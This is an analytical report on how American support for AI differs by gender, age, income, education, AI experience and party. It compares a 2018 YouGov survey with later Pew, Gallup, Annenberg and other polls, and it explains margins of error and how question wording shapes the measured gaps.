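# Demographic and partisan gaps in American public support for AI

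## How support for AI is measured, and what the 2018 survey found

Americans' support for artificial intelligence (AI) varies by gender, education, income, age, political party and experience with computing. Since 2018, men have stayed more favourable than women, while young adults, once more enthusiastic than older adults, have lost that enthusiasm. Democrats were initially more supportive than Republicans, but that gap closed, and Republicans became more supportive on several questions. The most detailed early measurement comes from a survey that the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in June 2018, and it is the natural baseline for later results.

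In this report, a gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two groups that give the same answer. Its size depends on what the pollster asked, who was reached, and which other factors the analyst controlled for.

### What surveys ask

The broadest question, which Zhang and Dafoe used, is whether people support or oppose the development of AI. Below, "support for developing AI" means the share who somewhat or strongly support it. Pew Research Center (2022) asks whether more AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Other questions cover the effect people expect AI to have on jobs or their own lives, the speed of its development, and trust in the companies that build it or the officials who regulate it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a single poll with separate questions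 on harm, trust, pace and concern.

These are different judgements. Someone may want AI developed but more slowly, or expect great benefits from it but distrust every company that builds it. A gap on one question therefore does not reliably predict the gap on another.

*What Americans Are Most Worried About When It Comes to Robots* (Morning Consult, 2017) reported on a poll of 2,200 American adults, of whom 41% thought AI was generally safe and 38% thought it was unsafe. Among women, 44% called AI unsafe, compared with 30% of men. *Poll Shows Strong Support for AI Regulation* (Scherer, 2017) reported that the same respondents differed much less on national regulation of AI, which was supported by 75% of women and 67% of men, and by 74% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats. Support for AI research rose with income, but support for regulation varied little, at 69% among people earning under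 $50,000 and 65% among those earning over $100,000.

The gender gap also existed outside the United States. In the European Commission's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (2017), a Eurobarometer survey from March of that year, 67% of men and 54% of women in the European Union viewed AI positively.

### Panels, adjustment and margins of error

Most surveys on AI now run online, with respondents from one of two kinds of panel. A probability-based panel is recruited by random sampling. Pew Research Center, for example, recruits its American Trends Panel by drawing residential addresses at random, so nearly every adult has some chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, whom the polling company matches or weights to resemble the population. YouGov describes using this method in *AI Technologies*, its poll from August 2023. Opt-in panels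 are far more common in this field. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found probability samples in only 18% of the 112 AI surveys whose sampling they could classify in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*

Dutwin (2025) argues that opt-in panels often match national benchmarks well but are less stable within subgroups, and is particularly concerned about Hispanic adults and people under 30. This matters for a study of gaps, which relies on subgroup figures. Dutwin directs AmeriSpeak, a rival probability-based panel, and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is still a reason to trust an opt-in survey's national total more than its figure for young people.

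A raw gap is the measured difference between two groups, without adjusting for other traits. Men and women differ in income, occupation and how many have studied computing, and any of these could produce part of a raw gender gap. An adjusted gap is what remains after a regression compares men and women who are alike on the other traits the analyst included. The raw gap describes the public as it is, which a politician would want to know, while the adjusted gap is more useful for explaining the difference.

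Sampling error is larger for a gap than for a national total, because each group is smaller than the whole sample and both shares are uncertain. For two separate groups the variances add. With p1 and p2 as the two shares and n1 and n2 as the numbers of respondents, the 95% margin of error of the gap is

1.96·√(d·[p1(1−p1)/n1 + p2(1−p2)/n2])

The term d is the design effect, the extra uncertainty that weighting adds. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) warns in *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) that design effects can substantially enlarge the margin of error. If d is 1.68, for example, 2,000 weighted interviews carry about as much information as 1,190 unweighted ones.

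In the 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe found that 47% of men and 35% of women supported developing AI, a gap of 12 points. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*, the methods appendix to their report, lists 952 men and 1,048 women. The sampling variance is 0.47 × 0.53 / 952, or 0.000262, for men and 0.35 × 0.65 / 1,048, or 0.000217, for women. The appendix gives no design effect, so this calculation borrows 1.68 from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults on a probability-based panel. The resulting margin of error for the gap is 5.6 points, about twice the 2.8 points for the whole sample. The gap is therefore clearly different from zero, but its plausible range is about 6 to 18 points.

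A change in a gap is even more uncertain than the gap itself, because it compares two gaps, each with its own error. If a second survey of the same size and design repeated the question, the margin of error on the change would be 5.6 × √2, or about 8 points. The gender gap would have to fall from 12 points to about 4 for the two surveys alone to show that it had narrowed.

The margin-of-error formula assumes random sampling, but the 2018 survey used an opt-in panel. *Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes AAPOR's position that a sampling margin for a self-selected sample is "misleading". The margins below are therefore best taken as minimum estimates of the survey's uncertainty.

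### The 2018 survey

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) reported on a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 6 and 14 June 2018. They worked with the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. YouGov selected the 2,000 from 2,387 people it interviewed, matching on gender, age, race and education, then weighted the sample by those traits, region and vote in the 2016 presidential election. Zhang and Dafoe pre-registered the analysis by publicly filing their plan before analysing the data, which left them less room to hunt for striking results.

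Respondents first read a short definition of AI as computer systems that do tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence, and that can do so without explicit human instructions. Each person then saw five current applications, drawn at random from a list of 14. The list, printed in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, includes translating languages, blocking spam, diagnosing skin cancer, detecting plagiarism, identifying people from photographs and predicting what someone will buy online. Respondents then rated how much they supported or opposed the development of AI.

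Of all respondents, 41% supported it (13% strongly), 22% opposed it, 28% neither supported nor opposed it, and 10% did not know.

Support differed widely between groups. The table lists these differences with their margins of error (calculated as above, with the same borrowed design effect) and the regression results.

| Groups compared | Support for developing AI | Raw gap (points) | Margin of error of the gap | Regression coefficient (standard error) |
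|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year degree v. high school or less | 57% v. 29% | 28 | ±7 | 0.18 (0.06) |
| Computer-science or programming experience v. none | 58% v. 31% | 27 | ±6 | 0.30 (0.06) |
| Household income above $100,000 v. below $30,000 | 59% v. 33% | 26 | ±9 | 0.16 (0.08) |
| Men v. women | 47% v. 35% | 12 | ±6 | 0.17 (0.05) |

"Experience" here covers a broad group. The background question offered several options, the least demanding of which was having taken at least one college-level course in computer science. Of the 735 respondents with experience, only 222 reported programming experience and 195 held a degree in computer science or engineering, so at least 318 had neither and seem to have qualified through the course alone. The 27-point gap is therefore between people with some exposure to the subject and people with none, rather than between programmers and everyone else.

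### What the regression adds

Zhang and Dafoe put all their demographic variables into one multiple regression. They scored the answers from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) and standardised the scores, so that the average was 0 and the standard deviation 1. Each coefficient gives the difference between a group and its comparison group, in standard deviations, with the other variables held constant. The published distribution of answers implies that one standard deviation is about 1.1 points on the original scale, so the coefficient of 0.17 for men is roughly a fifth of the distance from "somewhat support" to "strongly support".

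The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* lists every coefficient. The largest, 0.30, is for computer-science or programming experience. Democrats scored 0.20 higher than Republicans, but Republicans have been the more supportive party since December 2024 in the daily tracker that Jones (2024) describes in *Support for AI Development*. College graduates scored 0.18 above people with a high-school education or less, men 0.17 above women, people with no religion 0.16 above Christians, and households earning over $100,000 also 0.16 above those earning under $30,000. Compared with adults aged 18 to 37, those aged 38 to 53 scored 0.16 lower and those aged 54 to 72 scored 0.18 lower. People aged 73 and over also scored 0.16 lower, but with only 176 of them in the sample, the difference is not statistically significant.

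Race, employment, and an income between $30,000 and $70,000 made almost no difference to support for AI. Neither did attending college without completing a four-year degree, which had a coefficient of −0.01, so the education gap is between college graduates and everyone else. A degree in computer science or engineering added only 0.05, presumably because nearly everyone who had one already counted as experienced.

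Zhang and Dafoe describe the main differences as "not easily explained away by other characteristics". This is more accurate for the direction of the differences than for their size. The raw education gap is more than twice the raw gender gap, yet their regression coefficients are nearly equal. Graduates are also more likely to have high incomes and to have studied some computing, and much of their lead seems to disappear once the regression controls for this. The other variables appear to explain less of the gender gap. The income result is the least certain of those listed because it only just reaches significance in a regression with 19 coefficients, where about one would cross the 5% threshold by chance if none of the traits mattered.

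The traits in the regression explain about a tenth of the variation in answers, so most of the disagreement about AI in 2018 was between people with the same traits. This estimate applies the ordinary formula to the regression's F-statistic of 11.75, and it is approximate because the regression used weighting and robust standard errors.

The Democrats and Republicans in the 2018 survey may be more committed partisans than those in later polls. Like Pew, the survey counted independents who say they lean towards a party with that party, but it still classed 831 of its 2,000 respondents as independents or others, a large number for that method.

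### Low support and opposition

Across the whole sample, 41% were in favour, 22% were opposed, and the remaining 37% gave neutral answers or said "don't know". The 35% support among women therefore does not mean that the other 65% were opposed. Axios treated lack of support as opposition in *America is split over advancing artificial intelligence*, published when the results came out. It wrote that the 41% in favour left "a lot of other people opposing it", and named women, low earners and people without a degree or coding experience.

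Opposition by group would show how many non-supporters opposed AI and how many were neutral or unsure, but Zhang and Dafoe publish it only as a chart, without percentages in the text. Their totals still limit how high it could be in each group. People with no computing background made up 64% of the weighted sample, so even if every opponent of AI came from this group, no more than 34% of it could have been opposed. Since 69% of the group did not support AI, at least half of these non-supporters were neutral or unsure. The same arithmetic puts opposition among women at no more than about 42%, and the real figure must be a good deal lower because some men were also opposed. For people with a high-school education or less, the maximum is about 58%, which is too high to be informative.

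Even so, the gaps are real. The regression used the full scale from strong opposition to strong support, and it replaced each "don't know" with the overall average, which would tend to shrink the difference between a group that often gave that answer and one that seldom did. Men were still more supportive than women. The 2017 Morning Consult question is consistent with this result, because calling AI unsafe is clearly a negative judgement rather than indifference. Women were probably both less supportive and somewhat more opposed, but the published percentages do not show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

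The question's introduction may also well have raised support, because respondents first read five examples from a list of 14 AI applications, most of them useful or harmless and none mentioning weapons or lost jobs. Every respondent saw examples from this list, so there is no comparison group that saw none. The 2017 poll shows how much a negative prompt can matter. When Morning Consult told respondents that robots can cause mass unemployment, 51% said this made them less likely to support AI research and 31% said it made them more likely, according to Scherer. An introduction that raised support equally in every group would not change the gaps between them, but if it had a larger effect on people who knew little about AI than on those who had studied computing, it would have made the experience gap look smaller than it was.

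### Other questions in the same survey

Zhang and Dafoe also asked about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Support for developing it was weaker, with 31% in favour and 27% opposed. Men were still more supportive than women (39% against 25%), and the gaps by income (47% against 24%) and computing experience (45% against 23%) also remained. Graduates were more supportive than other respondents of AI in general, but not of high-level machine intelligence. The Center for the Governance of AI puts the coefficient for a four-year degree at 0.18 for AI in general and below 0.01 for high-level machine intelligence. The Democratic coefficient fell from 0.20 to 0.11 and was no longer significant.

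The pattern changed again when respondents were asked about AI risks that governments and companies should manage. Men and women gave nearly the same ratings, on a scale from 0 to 3, for the importance of preventing bias in AI hiring tools (a coefficient of 0.02). People aged 73 and over rated the problem 0.44 points higher than adults under 38 did, while people with computing or engineering degrees rated it 0.35 points lower than those without. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that older people's greater concern about such problems might explain their lower support for AI, although both attitudes could equally reflect the same general wariness.

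Every coefficient in the study has the same problem. Computing experience may make people more comfortable with AI, or people who already like technology may be more likely to take computing courses, and a single survey cannot separate the two. Controlling for income and education does not account for traits that the regression leaves out. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that the less supportive groups face more risk from automation and that women are more distrustful of technology. Both suggestions involve omitted traits, because the regression includes whether respondents had a job but not what the job was or how much they trusted new technology in general.

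## Repeated surveys on gender, age, education, income and experience with AI

### The national trend

Americans became much more worried about AI between 2022 and 2023. The longest national record comes from a Pew Research Center question about whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI. When Pew first asked it in November 2021, 37% of 10,260 adults were more concerned than excited. That share was 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has hardly moved since. It was 52% again in June 2026 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Concern jumped as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was reaching a wide public, although the surveys cannot show that one caused the other.

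Nobody appears to have repeated the 2018 question with the same breakdowns. Jones has come closest, asking a nearly identical question weekly from 2020 to 2022. Since April 2024, Jones has also run a daily survey that asks 11 people a day how much they agree that they support further development of AI. It had 8,551 respondents by the end of May 2026. They are volunteers on the research platform Prolific, and only about 5% are 65 or over. Jones has data on their sex, age and party, but not their education, income or experience with computing. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the critical gaps in the field. Most trends since 2018 therefore have to be traced by comparing answers to different questions.

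Even the national trend depends on the question asked. On Jones's scale of −3 to +3, support rose by about 0.4 points a year until April 2025 and then fell by about 1 point a year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a similar reversal in an annual survey run with Bentley University, where the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's figure for concern stayed between 50% and 52% throughout. People can come to expect less harm from AI without becoming excited about it, which may be why Pew's figure didn't show the temporary improvement.

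### Gender

The best recent evidence on gender comes from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew survey of 5,119 members of the American Trends Panel conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. The margins of error are 2.3 points for men and 2.1 for women, so the margin on a gap between them is about 3 points at most, half that of the 2018 survey. The table compares the results with those in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), for which Pew surveyed 5,410 adults on the same panel in August 2024.

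| Answer | Survey | Men | Women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | August 2024 | 15% | 7% | 8 |
| More concerned than excited | August 2024 | 46% | 55% | 9 |
| Positive effect on the United States | August 2024 | 22% | 12% | 10 |
| Positive effect on society | February 2026 | 22% | 11% | 11 |
| Negative effect on the United States | August 2024 | 32% | 37% | 5 |
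| Negative effect on society | February 2026 | 36% | 43% | 7 |
| Positive effect on themselves | February 2026 | 29% | 17% | 12 |
| Negative effect on themselves | February 2026 | 27% | 33% | 6 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | February 2026 | 58% | 68% | 10 |
| Have used or use a chatbot | August 2024 | 39% | 28% | 11 |
| Have used or use a chatbot | February 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 |

The gap in optimism went from 10 points to 11, but the margin of error for that change is about 3 points, and Pew had replaced "the U.S." with "society" in the question. There is no sign that the gap widened or narrowed. It is also close to the 12-point gap in 2018, although the 2018 question was about support for developing AI and drew far more positive answers.

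Jones's survey allows a rougher comparison, using a question worded more like the one from 2018. Between April 2024 and May 2026, men averaged 1.34 on the scale and women 0.67. Jones's confidence interval for the difference implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 for individual answers, so the gap is about 0.4 standard deviations. If support follows a bell curve, the 12-point gap in 2018 equals about 0.3 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.47. The two samples are too different to show that the gap grew, but it evidently did not fade.

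The published 2018 percentages left open whether women were more opposed to AI than men or just less sure about it. In the 2026 figures, they seem to be both, in roughly equal parts. Women were 12 points less likely than men to expect a positive effect on themselves, 6 points more likely to expect a negative one and 6 points more likely to be unsure (22% against 16%). Pessimism made up more of the difference in views about society, where women were 7 points more likely to expect harm and 3 points more likely to be unsure.

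Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) shows that women caught up with men in chatbot use within 18 months, while their attitudes stayed about as far apart as before. Part of the catching up could come from a change in wording, since Pew asked in 2024 whether people had ever used a chatbot and in 2026 whether they ever do. Still, trying a chatbot evidently does not bring women's views into line with men's, which counts against unfamiliarity as an explanation for women's lower enthusiasm. Regular or rewarding use might still matter, because men are more likely to use chatbots daily (27% against 20%) and to say that chatbots help their productivity (35% against 25%).

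Gallup's article discusses its results by age and party but not by gender, so the evidence on the gender gap after 2018 comes mainly from Pew and Jones.

### Age

The age gap has changed more than the gender gap. In 2018, adults under 38 supported AI more than older people did, and for several years afterwards Pew also found that young adults were less worried. The table, from McClain and Park, shows the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

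| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| Gap between oldest and youngest (points) | 12 | 16 | 19 | 20 | 9 | 4 |

The gap in concern between the oldest and youngest groups grew until 2024, because concern rose faster among older people, and then almost disappeared by 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by 9 among people aged 50 to 64. The youngest group is now 8 points more concerned than people aged 50 to 64. Scaling up the margins of error from February's larger sample to fit the June 2026 survey's 3,488 respondents gives a margin of about 6 points on that gap, so it is probably real but could be small.

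Young adults are still slightly more likely than older people to be enthusiastic about AI. In 2026, 11% of those under 30 were more excited than concerned, compared with 4% of people aged 65 and over. The share among those under 30 was down from 25% in 2021.

Young adults are now the most pessimistic age group about AI's wider effects. In August 2024, 21% of under-30s expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 31% a negative one, according to McClain and colleagues. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 14% of under-30s were positive about its effect on society and 48% were negative. Among people aged 65 and over, the positive share went from 14% to 15% and the negative share from 31% to 35%. The two age groups in between also changed little. The question's wording changed from "the U.S." to "society" for all age groups, so the change is unlikely to explain a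 large fall in only one of them.

Other surveys found similar results. In the Bentley-Gallup series, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. It was 10 points below the national figure in 2023 and 8 points above it in 2026. Gallup's article gives no sample size, so the margin of error for this group is unknown, but an 18-point swing relative to the national figure is large. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July 2026, of whom 1,241 had also taken part in February and March. In the later wave, 11% of under-30s expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years and 47% expected a negative one, compared with 21% and 30% of people aged 65 and over.

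Jones finds the same reversal on a question about support. Older respondents are now slightly more supportive than younger ones, a gap that emerged only late in the series. Support fell faster among the young, by an extra 0.092 points a year for each decade younger. At that rate, a 25-year-old's support would fall nearly 0.4 points a year more than a 65-year-old's.

The people in an age group change from one survey to the next. Many of the under-30s in Pew's 2026 survey were too young for its 2021 survey, so a more sceptical generation entering the group could explain part of the change. It cannot explain all of it, because only about a twelfth of people aged 18 to 29 leave the group each year, and Gallup's figure rose by 11 points between 2025 and 2026. Unless sampling error accounts for much of that rise, some young adults must have changed their minds.

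McClain and Park report that the share of under-30s in Pew's surveys who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup recorded a similar rise, from 62% to 75%, in a single year. The share of under-30s who told Gallup they had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose, from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. Fear for jobs is unlikely to fully explain why under-30s are clearly more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than people aged 30 to 64. On Pew's jobs question, under-30s have only caught up with those older groups, of whom 72% to 74% expect fewer jobs.

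### Income and education

People with high incomes remain more favourable to AI, especially when asked about their own lives. In its February 2026 survey, Pew divided respondents into three income tiers after adjusting family income for household size and local prices. For a family of three, the lower tier ends at about $51,900 and the upper tier begins at about $155,600.

| Expected effect of AI over 20 years | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income |
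|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for society | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Negative for society | 40% | 42% | 33% |
| Positive for themselves | 17% | 22% | 34% |
| Negative for themselves | 32% | 32% | 24% |

The 17-point gap between the upper and lower income tiers on personal benefit is larger than the gender gap on the same question. Much of the income gap reflects uncertainty, since 27% of people in the lower tier could not say how AI would affect them, compared with 11% in the upper tier. The middle tier is closer to the lower tier than to the upper one on every line of the table. Zhang and Dafoe's regression had a similar pattern at the lower end of the income range.

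These figures cannot establish whether the income gap has narrowed from its 26 points in 2018. The 2018 figure came from a different question and used a lower cut-off for low incomes, and Gottfried and colleagues list no earlier results for either of the 2026 questions.

There is even less evidence on education. Gottfried and colleagues break their main results down by gender, race, age, income and party, but not by education. The most useful later figures come from August 2023, when Pew Research Center asked whether AI was doing more to help or to hurt in particular areas. Among college graduates, 46% thought it was helping doctors provide good care, compared with 32% of people with less education. Americans with higher incomes also tended to find AI more helpful. But graduates were more negative about AI's effect on privacy, with 59% saying it did more harm than good, compared with 50%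 of other adults.

So graduates in 2023 saw more use in AI for some purposes and more danger in it for others, much as graduates in 2018 had supported AI in general but not high-level machine intelligence. The 14-point gap on medical care is half the raw education gap in support for AI in 2018, but Pew's comparison group also included people with some college education. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which surveyed 1,330 adults from an opt-in panel in May 2024, notes that earlier research had found no consistent pattern for either education or income. It is unknown whether the education gap of 2018 has lasted.

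### Experience with AI

Experience with programming or computer-science courses was associated with a 27-point gap in 2018, but no later survey in the series described here asks about it. *Adopting AI* (2023) uses surveys that measured experience with AI among 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, but the scale changed from 0–2 to 0–5, and the researchers chose not to compare the results. The closest substitutes are how much people have heard about AI, how often they use it, and whether they work on it professionally.

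Having heard a lot about AI is the loosest of these measures of experience, since it requires no technical knowledge and 48% of adults now say they have. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 29% of this group expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. But 31% of each group expected AI to affect them negatively. The gap in optimism was matched by a gap in uncertainty, with 12% of those who had heard a lot unsure, against 24% of those who had heard a little. Expectations for society followed much the same pattern, with 39% of those who had heard a lot and 41% of those who had heard a little expecting harm.

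Opinions differ much more by frequency of use. The Annenberg Public Policy Center counts people as heavy users if they used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and as non-users if they never used it in that time. In June and July 2026, heavy users were evenly split on AI's effect on the country, with 29% positive and 29% negative. Light users were 14% positive and 40% negative, and non-users were 9% positive and 54% negative. The 25-point gap in negative answers between heavy users and non-users has a margin of error of about 10 points, because there were only 253 non-users.

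As with computing experience in 2018, people may use AI because they already like it, and those who come to dislike it may stop using it. The two Annenberg waves give slight evidence of this. Between the winter and the summer, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of non-users who expected a negative effect rose from 46% to 54%. If users who were already disillusioned had stopped using AI, non-users as a group would have become more negative even if nobody changed their opinion between the waves. However, the rise in negative answers is within sampling error, and Annenberg does not publish how individuals moved between the groups.

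In Pew's February 2026 survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, the highest share of any age group, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over. Yet the under-30s were the most pessimistic about AI's effects. On Annenberg's measure of frequent use, people aged 30 to 49 were ahead of the under-30s, at 46% against 37%, but both groups use AI more than older people do. Because heavy users are more positive in general, differences in use cannot explain why the young are more negative than the old, and comparing young and old people who use AI equally often would probably make the age gap larger.

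Professional experience with AI is associated with the largest differences in opinion. For the 2025 report by McClain and colleagues, Pew surveyed 1,013 people living in the United States who had written for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 17% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned, compared with 11%. The experts had chosen careers in AI, so their optimism is weak evidence of how the same knowledge would affect other people's views. Only 12% of the experts on Pew's list took part, and Pew did not weight the answers because there is no reliable count of AI experts to weight them to.

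The gender gap was 27 points among the experts, compared with 10 among the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. Women made up about a fifth of the sample, or some 210 people, so the gap has a margin of error of about 7 points even if the respondents are treated as a random sample. The conferences ranged from machine-learning research to ethics and fairness, and some of the difference might reflect the fields in which men and women work. Still, a lack of technical knowledge cannot explain the gap between these women and their male colleagues. The women were also more optimistic than men in the general public, of whom only 22% expected a positive effect.

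## Repeated surveys on political party

In 2018, Democrats supported AI more than Republicans did, but that gap has since disappeared or reversed, depending on the question. Interpreting this change poses a problem that doesn't arise with gender and age, because answers about how the government handles AI also reflect opinions of whoever is in office.

### How the gap closed

The longest series by party comes from Pew Research Center's question about whether people feel concerned or excited about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) covers the series through June 2025. The Republican figure for 2023 appears in a news report on the same data, Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025).

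| More concerned than excited | November 2021 | 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45% | 59% | 50% |
| Democrats | 31% | 46% | 51% |
| Republicans minus Democrats (points) | 14 | 13 | −1 |

From 2021 to 2023, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between the parties barely changed during the national jump in worry that followed ChatGPT's release. The gap closed over the next two years because concern fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by another 5 among Democrats. Over the whole period, concern rose by 20 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans.

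The 1-point difference in 2025 is well within the margin of error of about 3 points. The parties' other answers were also similar, with 39% of each equally concerned and excited, and 11% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats more excited than concerned. McClain and Park break down Pew's June 2026 results by age but not by party, so it is unclear whether Democrats have since become the more concerned party on this question.

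Democrats have clearly become less confident in AI than Republicans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a repeated survey led by researchers at the university. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44% and 56%. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46%, so the reversal does not show in the national figure. The respondents were volunteers recruited to fill quotas, which makes the exact levels uncertain. But the gap swung by 23 points between two samples of about 5,000 people each, and quirks of recruitment are unlikely to account for that.

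Republicans overtook Democrats in Jones's tracker in December 2024, the month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. In the Rutgers series, Democrats were ahead in late 2024 and behind by 2026, and the Pew gap closed at some point between 2023 and June 2025. All three are consistent with a change around the election, though only Jones's series has enough observations to date the change.

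Some of the movement could come from people changing party rather than changing their minds about AI. Most of these surveys interview different people each time, and the people who called themselves Republicans in 2025 were not exactly the same group as in 2023. But swings of more than 20 points in under two years would require an improbable amount of party-switching.

### The size of the gap in 2026

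By 2026 Democrats were the more negative party on nearly every question that pollsters broke down by party, but the gap ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 points. The table adds three surveys to those by Pew and Annenberg. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on a probability-based panel from 24 to 28 September. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) reports the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked how risky AI is for society.

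| Answer | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Negative effect on the United States | Annenberg, June–July | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Negative effect on society | Gottfried and colleagues, February | 43% | 37% | 6 |
| Negative effect on jobs | Annenberg, June–July | 66% | 50% | 16 |
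| Negative effect on the environment | Annenberg, June–July | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Democrats and Republicans have similar views of AI's general effect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey found a 5-point gap in pessimism, within the margin of error of about 7 points (based on 643 Democrats, 515 Republicans and a design effect of 1.67). The 7-point gap in the spring was also within the margin. Pew found a similar gap of 6 points, which is probably real because its sample is about four times as large. In the Annenberg survey, the parties differed slightly more in optimism, with 22% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats expecting a positive effect. That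 gap is just outside its margin of error.

The wording of the question evidently matters a great deal, because the same Annenberg respondents who differed by 5 points on AI's effect on the country differed by 22 on whether the government had regulated it enough. The bigger gaps therefore need not come from the later survey dates, though two of them are from September, when warnings about the dangers of AI were prominent in the news. The question about overall effect also lets people answer that the good and bad will be equal, which 35% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans did. People with quite different worries can choose that answer, whereas answering a question about regulation or speed requires something closer to a position on policy.

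The gap also depends on how strongly an answer is worded. In the Wisconsin survey, about 85% of both parties see at least some risk to society, which leaves little room for a difference. In the YouGov poll, Democrats are nearly twice as likely as Republicans to choose "very serious". The questions differ, but the results suggest that the parties agree that AI is risky and disagree about how much it should worry people. YouGov also reports independents separately, at 45%, so its Democrats and Republicans may be more committed partisans than Pew's, which would widen the gap.

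The partisan gap also varies by subject. Annenberg's respondents were furthest apart on the environment, with smaller gaps on education (46% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans expected a negative effect) and privacy (74% and 65%). On medical research, 57% of each party expected a positive effect. Democrats were also more worried about their own jobs or hours (35% to 21% in the spring). This may partly reflect their occupations, since Bloom and Makridis find that Democrats more often work in those with high predicted exposure to AI.

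These gaps are not adjusted for age or gender, which differ between the parties. Axios (2026), reporting on its annual survey of company reputations with the Harris Poll, suggests that young people's fears about entry-level jobs explain part of the party shift, because younger voters lean Democratic. This effect is probably small. In the Annenberg survey, adults under 30 were about 7 points more likely than older adults to want more regulation. If the share of adults under 30 were 10 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, age would add less than 1 point to the 22-point party gap. Similarly, Pew found a 10-point gender gap on the question about the speed of AI, so if the share of women were 10 percentage points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, gender would add about 1 point to the party gap on that question.

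### Trust in regulators and companies

The largest partisan reversal is in confidence in government regulation of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that between 2024 and February 2026, the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The share went from 16 points higher among Republicans to 13 points higher among Democrats, while the national figure rose only from 62% to 67%.

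Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president during the first survey and Trump during the second. That alone makes it doubtful that the change was mainly about AI, and another Pew question adds to the doubt. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025 Pew asked Americans whether they trusted the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Republicans trusted the United States more than Democrats did, by 54% to 36%, while Democrats trusted the European Union more, by 54% to 33%. Because the more trusting party changed with the regulator, the answers must largely reflect opinions of the regulator rather than of whether AI can be regulated at all.

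Views of the economy changed in the same way. CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, interviewed the same people in October 2024 and in 2026. Democrats and Republicans largely swapped their assessments of the national economy, while independents' views barely changed. Because the respondents were the same, the swap is hard to explain by people changing parties. The AI surveys show a closely similar pattern but have no equivalent test.

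Answers to questions about AI regulation may depend partly on who is in government. Rutgers asked whether AI should be strictly regulated or minimally regulated to promote innovation, and 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans chose strict regulation. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, and 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans agreed. The Republican shares are almost identical, but the Democratic share is 18 points higher on the question about the government's record. Some of that difference probably reflects disapproval of the administration. However, the surveys also used different samples and answer options, so the 18-point difference does not measure that effect.

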